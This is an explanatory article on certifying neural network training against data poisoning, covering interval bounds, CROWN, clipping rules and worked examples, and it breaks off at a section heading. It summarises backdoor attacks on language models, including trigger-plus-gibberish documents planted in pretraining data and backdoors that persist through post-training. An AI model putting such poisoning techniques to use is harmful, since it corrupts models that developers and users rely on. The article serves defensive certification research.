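# Bounding the parameters that gradient descent can reach on poisoned data

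## Training as a function of its data, and the set of models it can reach

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training examples to change the model that training produces. The attacker may want the model to perform badly overall, or to get a few chosen inputs wrong while behaving normally on the rest. A backdoor is poisoning that takes effect only when a trigger, such as a particular phrase or a patch in an image, appears in the input. Large models are vulnerable to these attacks because their developers gather much of the training data from the public web, where outsiders can add or edit material.

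An attacker may need very little poisoned data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on text that contained a few documents pairing a trigger string with gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and ordinary text otherwise; with 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. In a second experiment, further training on clean data weakened a similar backdoor, but developers cannot count on that. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), backdoors from a poisoned pretraining corpus survived a complete and clean post-training pipeline in three models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

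Ordinary testing can miss a backdoor because the testers do not know the trigger. Defences that look for known attacks invite new attacks. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) calls this cycle an "arms race". A proof of robustness would end the cycle for the attacks it covers. Such a proof can be built by computing a region that contains every model the attacker could have caused, then showing that all the models in that region behave acceptably. Computing the region requires a precise description of training.

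### Training as a function

Write a model as f(x, θ), where x is the input and θ stands for the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The dataset D consists of N examples, each an input x with a label y. The loss L measures how far the model's output on an example lies from the label. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss. Training goes through the data in batches, small groups of examples, and updates the parameters once per batch. One pass through the whole dataset is an epoch. Stochastic gradient descent, the basic method, repeats this update:

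θ ← θ − α · (1/|B|) · Σ ∇L(f(x, θ), y), summing over the examples (x, y) in batch B.

The sum divided by the batch size |B| is the average gradient, and the learning rate α scales the step. Other optimisers, such as Adam, also use earlier gradients, which complicates the formula but doesn't change the argument. Let M be the whole training procedure, from the first update to the last. Then θ = M(D), where θ denotes the trained parameters and D the dataset.

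M is a function only if the same data always yield the same parameters. Ordinary training does not ensure this, because software draws the initial parameters at random and shuffles the examples. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025), which presents the general framework AGT, therefore fixes the initial parameters, the order of the data, and the hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, the batch size and the number of updates. An altered example occupies the same place in the same batches as the original. The resulting guarantee covers "a specific random seed" (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026, *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*), so a developer who retrains with another seed has to compute the bounds again. One can loosen these assumptions within AGT, but this requires more computation and weakens the bounds.

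AGT holds the hyperparameters fixed, so its guarantee does not cover an attack that works by changing the chosen learning rate. Developers often try several learning rates and keep the one that does best on held-out data, and poisoned examples could sway that choice. *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023), by contrast, treats such tuning as part of the learning algorithm.

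The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the model's architecture, the data, the seed and the parameters at every step, and uses this knowledge to plan the alterations.

### What the attacker may change

A perturbation model, written T(D), is the set of altered datasets that the attacker may produce from D. Its poisoning budget n is the largest number of examples the attacker may tamper with. Sosnin and colleagues define three perturbation models in their 2025 framework.

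Under bounded changes, the attacker picks up to n examples and moves each a limited distance. For every chosen example, the altered input x̃ and label ỹ must satisfy

‖x − x̃‖ ≤ ε and ‖y − ỹ‖ ≤ ν.

The bars denote a distance measure that the analyst chooses. With the common choice for inputs, ε limits the change to each feature separately, such as the brightness of each pixel. Setting ν = 0 describes an attacker who makes subtle edits to correctly labelled images without changing their labels, and setting ε = 0 describes one who changes only the labels.

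Under removal, the attacker deletes a set S of up to n examples, so that D̃ = D \ S. This is the natural model for a person who asks a company to delete their records, but it also applies to poisoning. If a developer suspects that an outsider contributed up to ten examples to D but cannot tell which, the clean dataset is D with at most ten examples removed, which is one of the possible D̃ when n = 10.

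Replacement is the most permissive of the three. The attacker deletes up to n examples and inserts the same number of arbitrary new ones:

D̃ = (D \ S) ∪ S̃, with |S| = |S̃| ≤ n.

The new examples don't have to be related to the old ones. The attack by Souly and colleagues is of this kind because it added whole new documents to the training data, each made of up to 1,000 characters from a genuine text, then the trigger, then gibberish. A guarantee against it would need a budget of at least 250. A guarantee for changes bounded by a tiny ε would not cover it.

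These definitions start from a clean dataset and list its poisoned versions, but a developer usually has data that may already be poisoned. For bounded changes and replacement, the definitions still work because both relations are symmetric. If an attacker could turn the clean data into the developer's data D, then T(D) also contains the clean data. So if every model trained on a dataset in T(D) gives a test input the same label, the developer knows that a clean run would have given that label too.

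### Every model the attacker could have caused

The reachable set is the set of all final parameters M(D̃) that training could produce on an allowed dataset D̃ in T(D). Meyer and colleagues, who study honest errors and social bias in data, illustrate it with a model that proposes a salary of $73,000 for a new employee. If the records might understate each woman's pay by up to $10,000 because of discrimination, many corrected datasets are plausible, and the models trained on them propose salaries from $68,000 to $83,000.

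A smaller example is a model with one parameter, f(x, θ) = θx, trained on two examples that both have input 1, with labels 2 and 4. Training starts at θ = 0 and uses mean squared error, a learning rate of 0.25, and both examples in each batch. The first update brings θ to 1.5 and the second to 2.25. If an attacker can shift one label by up to 1 in either direction, θ can take any value from 1.875 to 2.625 after two updates, and this interval is the reachable set.

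One can work that out by hand because the final θ here is 0.375 times the sum of the two labels. A neural network has no such simple formula, and retraining it on every allowed dataset would take too long. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) counts the datasets that removing examples can produce. With 13 examples and up to two deletions there are 92, and with 1,000 examples and up to ten deletions there are about 10²³. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images, and there are about 1.7 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 10 of them. A billion computers that had each retrained the model a billion times a second since the Big Bang would have covered roughly one case in 400,000. If the attacker can instead change the inputs within bounds, even one continuously varying pixel gives infinitely many datasets.

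The way out is to give up on listing the reachable set and enclose it instead. A valid parameter region Θ is any set of parameter values that contains M(D̃) for every D̃ in T(D). The simplest kind is a parameter box, which has a lower and an upper bound for each parameter separately. Let J(θ) be whatever the attacker wants to make large, for example the number of test inputs that the model with parameters θ gets wrong. Then

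max of J(M(D̃)) over all D̃ in T(D) ≤ max of J(θ) over all θ in Θ.

Every parameter value considered on the left is also considered on the right, so the right-hand maximum cannot be smaller. The right-hand side no longer involves the datasets. It involves only a network whose weights lie in a known region, and researchers already had techniques for bounding the outputs of such networks. The region does not depend on J, so an analyst can compute it once and then use it to study overall accuracy, a single prediction or a backdoor. A certificate is a proof, obtained in this way or another, that a stated property holds for every model in the reachable set.

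### Sound and complete methods

A certification method is sound if it never yields a false guarantee, and complete if it yields the guarantee whenever the guarantee is true. Enclosing the reachable set keeps soundness but usually sacrifices completeness, as the one-parameter model shows. Interval arithmetic, which carries only a lower and an upper limit from one step to the next, puts the final θ between 1.625 and 2.875. This interval contains the true one but is wider. It is enough to prove that the output for input 1 stays above 1.5. It can't prove that the output stays above 1.8, because it includes values below 1.8, even though every reachable model meets that threshold, the lowest having θ = 1.875.

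A failed certificate is not evidence that an attack exists, because the region may just be too loose. A loose enough region is vacuous, meaning that it is a valid bound but too wide to rule anything out. Trying actual attacks can provide the missing evidence. The damage done by any poisoned dataset is a lower bound on the worst case, and a certificate gives an upper bound.

The main methods for neural networks are sound but incomplete. The first complete method is the exact approach that Sosnin and colleagues published in 2026, which encodes the attacker's choices, every training update and the final test as a single problem for an optimisation solver. They demonstrated it on models with one linear layer and datasets of at most 320 examples. If the attacker can only flip labels, their software can also get an exact answer by retraining on every possible set of flips, but the number of combinations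 limits this to about four flips.

### Certifying training and certifying a finished network

The inequality above draws on an older field, which certifies a single prediction of a trained network. There the parameters are fixed and the attacker alters the input, for example by adding faint noise to a photograph. The task is to prove that the predicted label stays the same for every input within some distance ε of the original. Even this problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves it efficiently in all cases.

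*FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) gives two reasons why certifying training is harder than certifying a prediction. The attacker can make coordinated changes to many examples at once, and the computation is far deeper, since a prediction takes one pass through the network whereas training takes a forward and a backward pass for each example, usually over many epochs. The weights also become uncertain after the first update. The analysis then has to bound products of two unknowns, whereas each layer of a finished network multiplies uncertain inputs by known weights. Finding tight bounds on the final parameters is, in general, in a class of problems believed to be harder than the NP-complete ones (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024, *MIBP-Cert*).

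"Certified training" often refers to training that uses bounds to make a network resist inputs altered after deployment, and it does not protect against altered training data. FullCert covers both threats. Its certificate requires every model in the reachable set to give the correct label on every input within ε′ of the test input, where ε′ is a separate limit on changes made after training. Backdoors call for a combined guarantee of this kind because the attacker alters the training data and later places the trigger in the input.

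## Carrying a box of parameters through one gradient step

AGT and FullCert both enclose the reachable set in a parameter box and recompute the box at each training update. The box starts as a single point because every run begins from the same initial parameters. At each update, the software computes a new box that contains every result possible from any parameters in the current box and any change the attacker may make to the batch. If the current box contains every parameter value that an allowed dataset could have produced so far, the new box contains every value that one could produce after the update, so the box after the last update encloses the whole reachable set.

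The calculation inside each update is the ordinary one, with intervals in place of numbers.

### Arithmetic on intervals

An interval [a, b] stands for a number that may lie anywhere from a to b. Three rules cover most of what training needs:

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

[a, b] × [c, d] = [the smallest, the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd]

The lower bound of a difference is the lowest value of the first number minus the highest value of the second. Multiplication requires computing all four products of the endpoints, because the signs may differ. For a function that only rises or only falls, applying it to the two ends of the interval is enough.

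Each rule gives the exact range when the two numbers vary independently, but the range can be too wide when the same number occurs twice. If x lies in [0, 2], then x − x is always 0, yet the subtraction rule returns [−2, 2]. This range is still sound because it contains 0. Much of the slack in interval methods comes from such repetition.

Most of the work in a neural network consists of matrix products. Graphics processors are fast at multiplying whole matrices and much slower at comparing four products for every pair of entries. FullCert therefore uses a rule that Siegfried Rump published in 1999, and AGT uses the same rule or a close relative. It describes an interval matrix A by its centre m_A, which holds the midpoint of each entry's interval, and its radius r_A, which holds half the width. The centre of the product C = AB is the product of the two centres, and its radius is

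r_C = r_A |m_B| + (|m_A| + r_A) r_B

where the bars remove the minus sign from every negative entry. To see why this works, write any matrix in A as m_A + a and any matrix in B as m_B + b, where no entry of a or b is larger in size than the matching radius. Multiplying out gives m_A m_B + m_A b + a m_B + ab. The first term is the centre. The other three can be no larger than |m_A| r_B, r_A |m_B| and r_A r_B, and these add up to the radius in the rule.

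The centre-radius rule is exact if one of the two matrices has zero width, but otherwise it can be loose. For a weight in [0.8, 1] and an input in [0, 2], the four endpoint products give the true range, [0, 2], while the centre-radius rule gives 0.9 ± 1.1, which is [−0.2, 2].

### The forward pass

Layer k of a fully connected network multiplies the values from the previous layer by a weight matrix Wₖ, adds a vector of biases bₖ, and applies an activation function. The usual choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. Write ẑₖ for the values before the activation and zₖ for the values after it:

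ẑₖ = Wₖ zₖ₋₁ + bₖ and zₖ = ReLU(ẑₖ), where z₀ is the input x.

If the attacker may move each input feature by up to ε, then z₀ starts as the interval [x − ε, x + ε]. When the perturbation model limits the straight-line distance instead, Sosnin and colleagues draw a box around the allowed region. The resulting bounds are still sound but loose, since for an image with 784 pixels the corners of the box lie 28 times as far from x as the attacker can go. In both cases, the software then applies the matrix rule, adds the interval for the biases, takes the ReLU of both ends, and moves on to the next layer.

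From the second update on, the model's output is uncertain even on an example that the attacker never touched, because poisoned examples in earlier batches may have changed the weights.

### The gradient of the loss

Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, starts from the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output ŷ. For squared error this derivative is 2(ŷ − y). If the output lies in [ŷ_L, ŷ_U] and the attacker may move the label by up to ν, the derivative lies in

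[2(ŷ_L − y − ν), 2(ŷ_U − y + ν)].

For two classes labelled 1 and −1, hinge loss is max(0, 1 − yŷ). Its derivative with respect to ŷ is −y when yŷ is at most 1, and 0 when yŷ is greater than 1, where the model already classifies the example correctly. If the whole output interval lies on one side of this threshold, the derivative is a single known number. If the interval straddles the threshold, the bound has to include both −y and 0.

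Classifiers with many classes usually turn their outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, pᵢ = exp(ŷᵢ) / Σ exp(ŷⱼ), and use cross-entropy as the loss. The derivative of the loss with respect to each output is then that class's probability, minus 1 if the class is the labelled one. Because ŷᵢ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, bounding the two separately gives too wide a range for the probability. For example, if there are two classes whose outputs both lie in [0, 2], dividing the lowest numerator by the highest denominator, and the highest by the lowest, gives a range of 0.07 to 3.69, even though no probability can exceed 1. FullCert, by Lorenz and colleagues, instead gives ŷᵢ the same value in both places. The probability rises with ŷᵢ and falls with every other output, so its extremes lie at the ends of the intervals, and the range becomes [0.12, 0.88]. This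 range is exact for each class on its own, but the bounds are still loose for the two classes together, because their probabilities always add up to 1 while the intervals allow any total from 0.24 to 1.76.

Label flips widen the bounds further. In the same example, the derivative for the labelled class lies in [−0.88, −0.12] if the attacker cannot change the label. If the attacker can, the interval must cover both cases and becomes [−0.88, 0.88]. Sosnin and colleagues found that AGT's guarantees are weaker for problems with many classes than for regression or two-class problems, and attribute this partly to the loose bounds on cross-entropy. With two classes, a network can have a single output. The derivative is then an increasing function of that output, minus the label, so the endpoints of the output's interval give the derivative's exact range.

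### The backward pass

Write gₖ for the derivative of the loss with respect to ẑₖ. Backpropagation goes from the last layer to the first and uses these formulas at each one:

∂L/∂Wₖ = gₖ zₖ₋₁ᵀ and ∂L/∂bₖ = gₖ

∂L/∂zₖ₋₁ = Wₖᵀ gₖ

gₖ₋₁ = ReLU′(ẑₖ₋₁) ∘ ∂L/∂zₖ₋₁

The superscript T means swapping a matrix's rows and columns, and ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. Every factor now has an interval. The interval for gₖ at the last layer comes from the loss gradient, the one for Wₖ comes from the parameter box, and those for zₖ₋₁ and ẑₖ₋₁ come from the forward pass.

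ReLU′ is the slope of ReLU, which is 0 for negative values and 1 for positive ones. If the interval for a neuron's ẑ is entirely negative, the neuron is off and passes no gradient back. If the interval is entirely positive, the gradient passes through unchanged. If the interval contains 0, the attacker may be able to switch the neuron on or off, so the slope's interval is [0, 1]. This loosens the bounds in two ways. The interval includes values between 0 and 1, which the true slope never takes. Also, a neuron that is off has both an activation of 0 and a slope of 0, but the intervals allow an activation of 0 with a slope of 1.

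The pass ends with an interval for every entry of the per-sample gradient, the gradient of the loss on one training example. When the attacker can make bounded changes to some examples, AGT computes this interval twice for each example. The first interval uses the unaltered example, so all its width comes from the parameter box, and the second also allows for changes to the example. The difference between them is how much altering the example could widen the interval, and AGT uses it when combining the gradients of a batch under a limited poisoning budget. In FullCert, the attacker can alter every example, so only the second interval is needed.

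### The parameter update

Let [Δ_L, Δ_U] be the interval for the average gradient over the batch. The new bounds for each parameter are

θ_L ← θ_L − α Δ_U

θ_U ← θ_U − α Δ_L

which is the subtraction rule again. The parameter θ appears twice here, because the gradient depends on it too. This explains why interval arithmetic gave too wide a range for the one-parameter model θx, where the attacker may shift one label by up to 1. After the first update θ lies in [1.25, 1.75]. The average gradient at the second update is 2θ minus the sum of the two labels, and interval arithmetic places it in [−4.5, −1.5]. Subtracting 0.25 times that interval from [1.25, 1.75] gives [1.625, 2.875].

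All of this slack arises because θ appears more than once in the update. Simplifying the update by hand to 0.5θ + 0.25 × (the sum of the labels) leaves a single θ, and the same interval rules then give the exact reachable set, [1.875, 2.625]. A deep network's update does not simplify in this way because its gradient depends on the parameters through many layers. The plain subtraction rule also adds the gradient's width to the parameter's width, so the box never shrinks, which becomes a serious problem over many updates.

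### A full step in numbers

Lorenz and colleagues illustrate MIBP-Cert, their solver-based successor to FullCert, with a network small enough to follow by hand. Its single training example has inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 and the label 1. The attacker may move each input by up to 1, so both lie in [0, 2]. Two hidden neurons compute

x₃ = w₁₁x₁ + w₂₁x₂ and x₄ = w₁₂x₁ + w₂₂x₂

with starting weights w₁₁ = 1, w₂₁ = 1, w₁₂ = 1 and w₂₂ = −1. ReLU turns x₃ into x₅ and x₄ into x₆. The output is x₇ = w₅x₅ + w₆x₆, with w₅ = −1 and w₆ = 1. There are no biases, and the loss is hinge loss.

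In the forward pass, x₃ = x₁ + x₂ lies in [0, 4] and x₄ = x₁ − x₂ lies in [−2, 2]. After ReLU, x₅ lies in [0, 4] and x₆ in [0, 2]. The output therefore lies in [−4, 0] + [0, 2] = [−4, 2].

The output cannot reach the upper bound of 2. That would require x₅ = 0, which happens only if both inputs are 0, and x₆ = 2, which happens only if x₁ is 2. The output is −(x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = −2x₂ when x₁ is larger than x₂, and −(x₁ + x₂) otherwise. Neither expression can be positive, so the exact range is [−4, 0].

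The error then affects the gradient. The true output never exceeds 1, so the true hinge derivative is always −1. But the interval for x₇ extends to 2, so interval arithmetic gives a derivative in [−1, 0]. Backpropagating through the output weights puts the derivative with respect to x₅ in [0, 1] and the derivative with respect to x₆ in [−1, 0]. The intervals for x₃ and x₄ both contain 0, so both ReLU slopes are [0, 1], and the derivatives with respect to x₃ and x₄ are again in [0, 1] and [−1, 0]. Multiplying each weight's input by the matching derivative gives the gradients, and a step with learning rate 0.1 gives the new weights.

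| Weight | Start | Gradient interval | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁₁ | 1 | [0, 2] | [0.8, 1] |
| w₂₁ | 1 | [0, 2] | [0.8, 1] |
| w₁₂ | 1 | [−2, 0] | [1, 1.2] |
| w₂₂ | −1 | [−2, 0] | [−1, −0.8] |
| w₅ | −1 | [−4, 0] | [−1, −0.6] |
| w₆ | 1 | [−2, 0] | [1, 1.2] |

Each interval, considered separately, is as tight as possible. The attacker can push each weight to either end of its interval, except that w₂₂ can only get arbitrarily close to −0.8. The loose bound on the derivative did not widen these intervals because every gradient could already be 0 for some allowed input.

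The box as a whole is still too big, because it bounds each weight separately even though their changes are linked. The true gradients of w₁₁, w₂₁ and w₅ are x₁, x₂ and −(x₁ + x₂). These always sum to zero, so w₅ + w₁₁ + w₂₁ equals 1 after the update whatever the attacker did, but the box allows any total from 0.6 to 1.4.

The loss of precision shows up in the next forward pass. If training returns to the same altered example, the endpoint rules put the output under the new weights in [−4, 2.88], and Rump's faster rule puts it in [−4.26, 3.92]. The true range is [−1.92, 1.6], with the maximum at x₁ = 2, x₂ = 0 and the minimum at x₁ = x₂ = 2. The attacker chooses x₁ and x₂ only once, but they now occur in the inputs and, through the first update, in all six weights. Interval arithmetic treats each occurrence as a separate unknown, as if the attacker could choose a new value every time.

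### Linear bounds in the forward pass

A method that tracks how each value depends on the input can avoid some of this. In their 2024 paper, Sosnin and colleagues adapted CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018 to certify trained networks. CROWN bounds each ReLU above and below with straight lines over the range of values the neuron can receive. Starting at the output, it substitutes these lines layer by layer until it has upper and lower bounds on the output that are linear functions of the network's input. It inserts the interval for the input only at the end, after any terms that cancel are gone.

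In the two-input network, x₄ lies in [−2, 2], and over that range ReLU(x₄) never exceeds the line 0.5x₄ + 1. ReLU has no effect on x₃, which is never negative. Substituting gives

x₇ ≤ −(x₁ + x₂) + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1 = 1 − 0.5x₁ − 1.5x₂

which is at most 1. The output interval shrinks from [−4, 2] to [−4, 1]. This is still wider than the true range, but it is now narrow enough to prove that the hinge derivative is −1.

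The sign of a neuron's coefficient determines whether to substitute the neuron's upper or lower line. When the weights are intervals, the coefficient is also an interval, and its sign is unknown if the interval contains 0. Sosnin and colleagues then use a constant bound for that neuron instead of a line, which loses the dependence on the input along that path.

Their version of CROWN is also not always tighter than plain intervals. For example, a network without activation functions could copy its input x into two neurons, subtract one from the other, and multiply the result by a weight a, so that its output is always 0. If x lies in [0, 1] and a = 1, plain intervals work forwards from the input and return [−1, 1], while CROWN combines the layers first, finds that the coefficient of x is 0, and returns exactly 0. If instead x = 1 and a lies in [0, 1], plain intervals give exactly 0, because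 the subtraction happens before the multiplication by the uncertain weight. CROWN starts from that weight, multiplies it into both branches, and returns [−1, 1].

When a model trains on poisoned data, both the data and the parameters are uncertain. On a dataset of household electricity use, Sosnin and colleagues found that CROWN gave narrower parameter boxes for deeper networks, while plain interval bounds could do better for shallow, wide ones. In their other experiments, they compute both and keep the tighter bound for each entry.

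They use plain intervals for the whole backward pass. Linear bounds could also cover it, but they fit the loss gradient badly. For softmax, they can be orders of magnitude looser than the trivial bounds of 0 and 1 on a probability.

### Running time and rounding

Rump's rule replaces one matrix product with three, or four if the software also controls rounding. Sosnin and colleagues therefore estimate that an interval step takes about four times as much computation as an ordinary forward and backward pass. This factor does not grow with the network, because both ordinary training and interval AGT take time proportional to bmn² for batches of b examples and m layers of n neurons. CROWN takes time proportional to bm²n³, which is much slower for wide networks.

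Sosnin and colleagues report that AGT typically takes less than twice as long as normal training, but their 2024 timings, on a server with two GPUs, vary more than this suggests.

| Training task | AGT, seconds per update | Ordinary training, seconds per update | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity use | 0.25 | 0.12 | 2.1 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Retinal scans | 0.96 | 0.10 | 9.6 |
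| Steering a car from video | 53 | 42 | 1.3 |

Two of the four tasks meet the claim and one narrowly misses it. The fourth, on retinal scans, took almost ten times as long, and the paper gives no reason. A ratio below four is possible because each update also includes work that computing the bounds does not increase, such as loading data.

FullCert's overhead was larger. Training a two-layer network for 100 epochs on Two-Moons, a toy dataset of points in two interlocking half circles, took 7.6 seconds with bounds and 0.5 without. On MNIST images of the digits 1 and 7, an epoch took 2 seconds with bounds and 0.38 without. Lorenz and colleagues attribute this to their own library, BoundFlow, which is less optimised than PyTorch, the standard library they compared it with. When they later timed the interval methods on Two-Moons, FullCert and AGT with plain intervals both took 0.014 seconds per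 epoch, and AGT with CROWN took 0.05.

The proofs behind these bounds assume exact arithmetic, but computers round almost every result. A lower bound that is rounded up may slightly exceed the value it bounds. Rigorous software avoids this by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. *An a posteriori verification method for generalized real-symmetric eigenvalue problems* (2019), which concerns large calculations in physics, describes how to do this for matrices by computing the product twice, once rounding down and once rounding up, so that the true product must lie between the two results. This requires matrix routines that let the programmer set the rounding direction.

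FullCert runs on PyTorch, which does not support sound arithmetic of this kind. Lorenz and colleagues therefore warn that their implementation may be numerically imprecise, even though the underlying mathematics is sound. They expect the effect to be negligible and note that earlier certifiers have the same limitation. Sosnin and colleagues also built AGT on PyTorch, so the caveat very likely applies there too. Rounding errors should not matter for a certificate that holds by a wide margin. If the margin is about as small as those errors, the certificate is strong evidence of robustness but not a proof.

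## Limiting how many examples the attacker controls

The backward pass gives an interval for every entry of every per-sample gradient. To bound the parameter update, we need an interval for the average of these gradients over the batch. Averaging the intervals as if every example were altered is sound, and it is the right calculation for FullCert, whose attacker may alter them all. But if the attacker can tamper with only n of the b examples in a batch, this bound is much too wide, because the other b − n are clean. Sosnin and colleagues' 2025 framework therefore has a separate averaging rule for each perturbation model.

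The rules treat one parameter at a time. For a given parameter, let [Lᵢ, Uᵢ] be the interval for the gradient of example i when nobody has altered that example, so that its width comes only from poisoning in earlier batches. Take a batch of four examples with the intervals

[0.9, 1.1], [−0.2, 0], [0.3, 0.5], [−1.1, −0.9].

If the attacker leaves this batch alone, the average gradient lies in [−0.025, 0.175].

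### Removal

When the attacker deletes n examples, the average of the rest is highest if the deleted examples had the lowest gradients. So AGT averages the b − n largest upper ends, and does the reverse for the lower bound:

upper = (sum of the b − n largest Uᵢ) / (b − n)

lower = (sum of the b − n smallest Lᵢ) / (b − n)

With n = 1, we drop −0.9 from the upper ends 1.1, 0, 0.5 and −0.9 and average the other three, which gives an upper bound of 1.6/3 ≈ 0.533. For the lower bound, we drop 0.9 from the lower ends and average the other three, which gives −0.333.

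The proof of the rule starts with the case where the parameters are known, so each gradient is a single number. No b − n of these numbers can average more than the b − n largest. Deleting fewer than n examples does not help the attacker, because dropping the lowest number in a list never reduces the average. When the parameters vary over the box, gradient i is at most Uᵢ, so the sum of any b − n gradients is at most the sum of the b − n largest upper ends.

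"Largest" here takes the sign into account. Sosnin and colleagues describe the sorting as "by magnitude", but ranking the ends by absolute size would be unsound. It would keep −0.9 and drop 0, giving an upper bound of 0.233, even though deleting the fourth example could bring the average to 0.533.

### Replacement, and why it needs clipping

Under replacement, the attacker replaces each removed example with one of their choice, whose gradient can be arbitrarily large. For the one-parameter model θx with squared error, the gradient is 2x(θx − y), which grows without limit as the attacker raises or lowers the label y. A single such example would make the parameter box infinite.

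AGT avoids this by changing the training procedure. Before averaging, it clips every entry of every per-sample gradient to the range from −κ to κ. Entries inside the range stay as they are, and entries outside it move to the nearer end. A new example can then add at most κ to the sum, or subtract at most κ:

upper = (sum of the b − n largest Uᵢ + nκ) / b

lower = (sum of the b − n smallest Lᵢ − nκ) / b

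The divisor is b because the batch size does not change. With κ = 2, the bounds for the four examples are (1.6 + 2)/4 = 0.9 and (−1 − 2)/4 = −0.75.

The interval ends Lᵢ and Uᵢ must now bound the clipped gradients. Clipping never reverses the order of two numbers, so clipping both ends of each interval is enough. Without this step, the guarantee could fail. For example, if κ = 2 and the upper end before clipping is −3, a gradient of −3 is clipped to −2, which lies above that end.

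The proof extends the one for removal. The b − n examples that remain contribute at most the sum of the b − n largest upper ends, and each new example contributes at most κ. If the attacker replaces fewer than n examples, extra original examples remain, but their clipped gradients are also at most κ. In the written proofs, the intermediate steps, which treat a single parameter, mistakenly sum all b upper ends instead of the b − n largest. That would give 0.675 in the example, which is too low. The final formulas and the theorems have the correct sum.

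Clipping changes the trained model even if nobody has poisoned the data. The box encloses the models that clipped training can produce, but a model trained without clipping may lie outside it, so a developer who doesn't clip gets no guarantee. AGT can analyse ordinary training without clipping if the attacker can only remove examples or change them by a bounded amount.

A lower threshold narrows the bounds. In the example, κ = 1 gives [−0.475, 0.625] and κ = 0.5 gives [−0.225, 0.375]. But a lower threshold also clips the gradients of clean examples more, and once every gradient entry is larger in magnitude than κ, clipping keeps only the sign of each entry. The thresholds in the 2025 experiments range from 0.02 to 0.9. For a model that classifies retinal scans, Sosnin and colleagues write that increasing κ can raise the accuracy they can prove but lower the model's ordinary accuracy. The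 rule suggests the opposite, since a larger κ never narrows the interval for a given parameter box. They may mean stronger clipping, which is a smaller κ.

Differentially private training, which limits what a model reveals about any one person's data, usually clips by scaling down all the entries of a gradient by the same factor when the gradient's length exceeds a limit. *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training* (Wicker, Sosnin and colleagues, 2024) instead clips each entry separately, because intervals are easier to propagate through that operation. The common scaling factor depends on every entry, so bounding it would mean dividing by an uncertain length. The drawback of clipping each entry separately is that it can change the gradient's direction. With a threshold of 1, the gradient (4, 1) becomes (1, 1), whereas scaling it to length 1 gives (0.97,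 0.24).

Wicker and colleagues also cover removal and replacement with a single formula, for up to r deleted and a added examples:

upper = (sum of the b − r largest Uᵢ + aκ) / (b − r + a)

Setting a = 0 gives the removal rule, and setting a = r = n gives the replacement rule. With r = 0, the formula describes an attacker who can only insert examples. One insertion into the batch of four gives the interval [−0.42, 0.54], which is much narrower than the interval for one replacement.

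### Bounded changes

For bounded changes, AGT uses its second interval [L̃ᵢ, Ũᵢ] for each example, which also allows for changes to that example. The difference Ũᵢ − Uᵢ is the extra effect of altering example i, and AGT adds the n largest of these to the clean sum:

upper = (sum of all Uᵢ + sum of the n largest Ũᵢ − Uᵢ) / b

lower = (sum of all Lᵢ + sum of the n lowest L̃ᵢ − Lᵢ) / b

Suppose the second intervals for the four examples are [0.5, 1.6], [−0.5, 0.2], [0.1, 0.8] and [−1.3, −0.2]. The extra effects on the upper ends are 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, so the attacker's best choice for the upper bound is the fourth example, even though its gradient is the lowest. The upper bound is (0.7 + 0.7)/4 = 0.35. For the lower bound, the best choice is the first example, which gives −0.125. If the attacker could alter all four examples, the bounds would be [−0.3, 0.6].

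The proof regroups the terms of the sum. If the attacker alters a particular set of n examples, the sum is at most the total of Ũᵢ over those examples and Uᵢ over the others. This total equals the sum of all the Uᵢ plus the extra effects, Ũᵢ − Uᵢ, of the altered examples. Those extra effects add up to at most the sum of the n largest.

Because the rule adds up extra effects, a few drastic changes can widen the bounds as much as many slight ones. When Sosnin and colleagues trained a small classifier on the half-circle data in 2024, allowing five flipped labels gave bounds about as wide as allowing small changes to the inputs of 200 examples. In regression, where labels can also change by small amounts, changing a label does less harm than changing an input by the same amount, since the input affects both the forward and the backward pass.

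With 3,000 points of the same kind, Sosnin and colleagues found in 2025 that removal gave the tightest guarantees and replacement the loosest. For the same n and clipping, replacement is always looser than removal, because swapping a deleted example for one with the maximum gradient κ can only raise the average. Whether removal or bounded changes gives the tighter guarantee depends on how far the attacker may move an example. As the permitted changes shrink to zero, the interval for bounded changes shrinks to the clean one, while the interval for removal stays wide.

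### Each parameter gets its own worst examples

AGT picks the worst n examples separately for every parameter, but a real attacker has to pick one set of examples for the whole model. Suppose the model in the example has a second parameter, for which the four gradients are exactly −1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. Under removal with n = 1, its average gradient is highest, at 0.467, when the attacker deletes the first example. The first parameter reaches its upper bound of 0.533 only when the attacker deletes the fourth, so no single deletion reaches both bounds.

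| Deleted example | Highest average, first parameter | Average, second parameter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.175 | 0.1 |
| First | −0.133 | 0.467 |
| Second | 0.233 | 0.067 |
| Third | 0.067 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0.533 | −0.133 |

The box contains the point (0.533, 0.467), but no deletion produces a point near it. The mismatch gets worse as models grow. An attacker who can delete at most one example from a batch of 1,000 has 1,001 options, while a model with a million parameters has two million bounds, and different bounds may rely on different deletions.

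Sosnin and colleagues accept this because a box cannot represent the fact that two of its sides depend on the same deletion. Separate selection also takes little computation, since the time for each parameter is proportional to the batch size and a graphics processor can handle many parameters at once.

### The budget starts afresh in every batch

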